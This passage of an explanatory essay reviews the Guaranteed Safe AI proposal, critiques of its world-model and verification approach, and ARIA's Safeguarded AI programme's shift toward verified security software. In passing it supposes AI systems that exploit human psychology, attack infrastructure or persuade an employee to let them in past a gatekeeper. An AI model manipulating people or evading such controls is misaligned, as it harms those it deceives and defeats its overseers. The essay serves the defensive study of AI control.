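*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a proposal for powerful AI systems. It requires a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result must be quantitative, but a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm is enough in place of a complete proof.

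The example of the car in its lane has all three parts, and the formula for the car's next position is the world model. A world model can leave out details that don't matter for the specification, but it has to include every relevant effect. Where people are unsure what can happen, the model should, if possible, allow more outcomes than can really occur.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can write such a model for the messy parts of the world, because physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with the rules, a prover would need far more accurate data about the starting conditions than anyone can collect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving that a piece of DNA is harmless would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because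 people don't know what all human DNA does.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have good formal models derived from them. Another commenter objected that each approximation fits one kind of problem, and that engineers usually rely on measurements and wide safety margins instead of deriving anything from particle physics. That objection seems right, since the laws of particles don't provide a usable model of a cell or a crowd. Omohundro's better argument is that people can design systems whose safety is provable, but this applies only to those systems, not to the people and organisms around them.

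Martinez Suñe correctly objected that Dickson had misdescribed the proposal, which does not promise a failure rate of zero. But an upper bound on the probability of harm also depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out a way of causing harm, the calculated probability is too low.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, says the proposal is aimed at AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on that post asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, and no one seems to have a good answer. If the model allows people to react to a message in any way, no message is provably safe, but a more restrictive model may leave out the reaction that a manipulative system would aim for. Another critic objected that run-time monitoring would be pointless if there were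 a guarantee. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when the world departs from it.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour has theoretical limits, partly because even simple forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness by itself proves little about practice, since verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete and tools often succeed at it.

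### What ARIA's programme has done

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has put £59 million into testing these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. This would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which lets through only what it can verify.

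The programme has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million competition for a team to develop the machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might refrain from making dangerous AI openly available. A safer way of deploying AI reduces the danger much less if anyone can get the same abilities without using it.

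Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, then became its director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, she writes that early international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and on tools with which AI agents can write specifications, models and proofs. Theory teams are still working on languages for world models that combine software, physical motion and uncertainty. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several of the theory projects as closed and at least eleven as active.

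ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to the critics' arguments. Even so, the programme has moved to the area where the objections are weakest. The world model for security software consists mainly of a programming language and a processor, both of which people can define. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million to between three and six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs. Other specialists will then attack the software. By mid-November 2026, ARIA had not announced the winners of its first call.

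Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. A verified firewall could protect a power station against an attack by an AI system, but the proof would not make the system less likely to attack, nor would it stop the system from persuading an employee to let it in.
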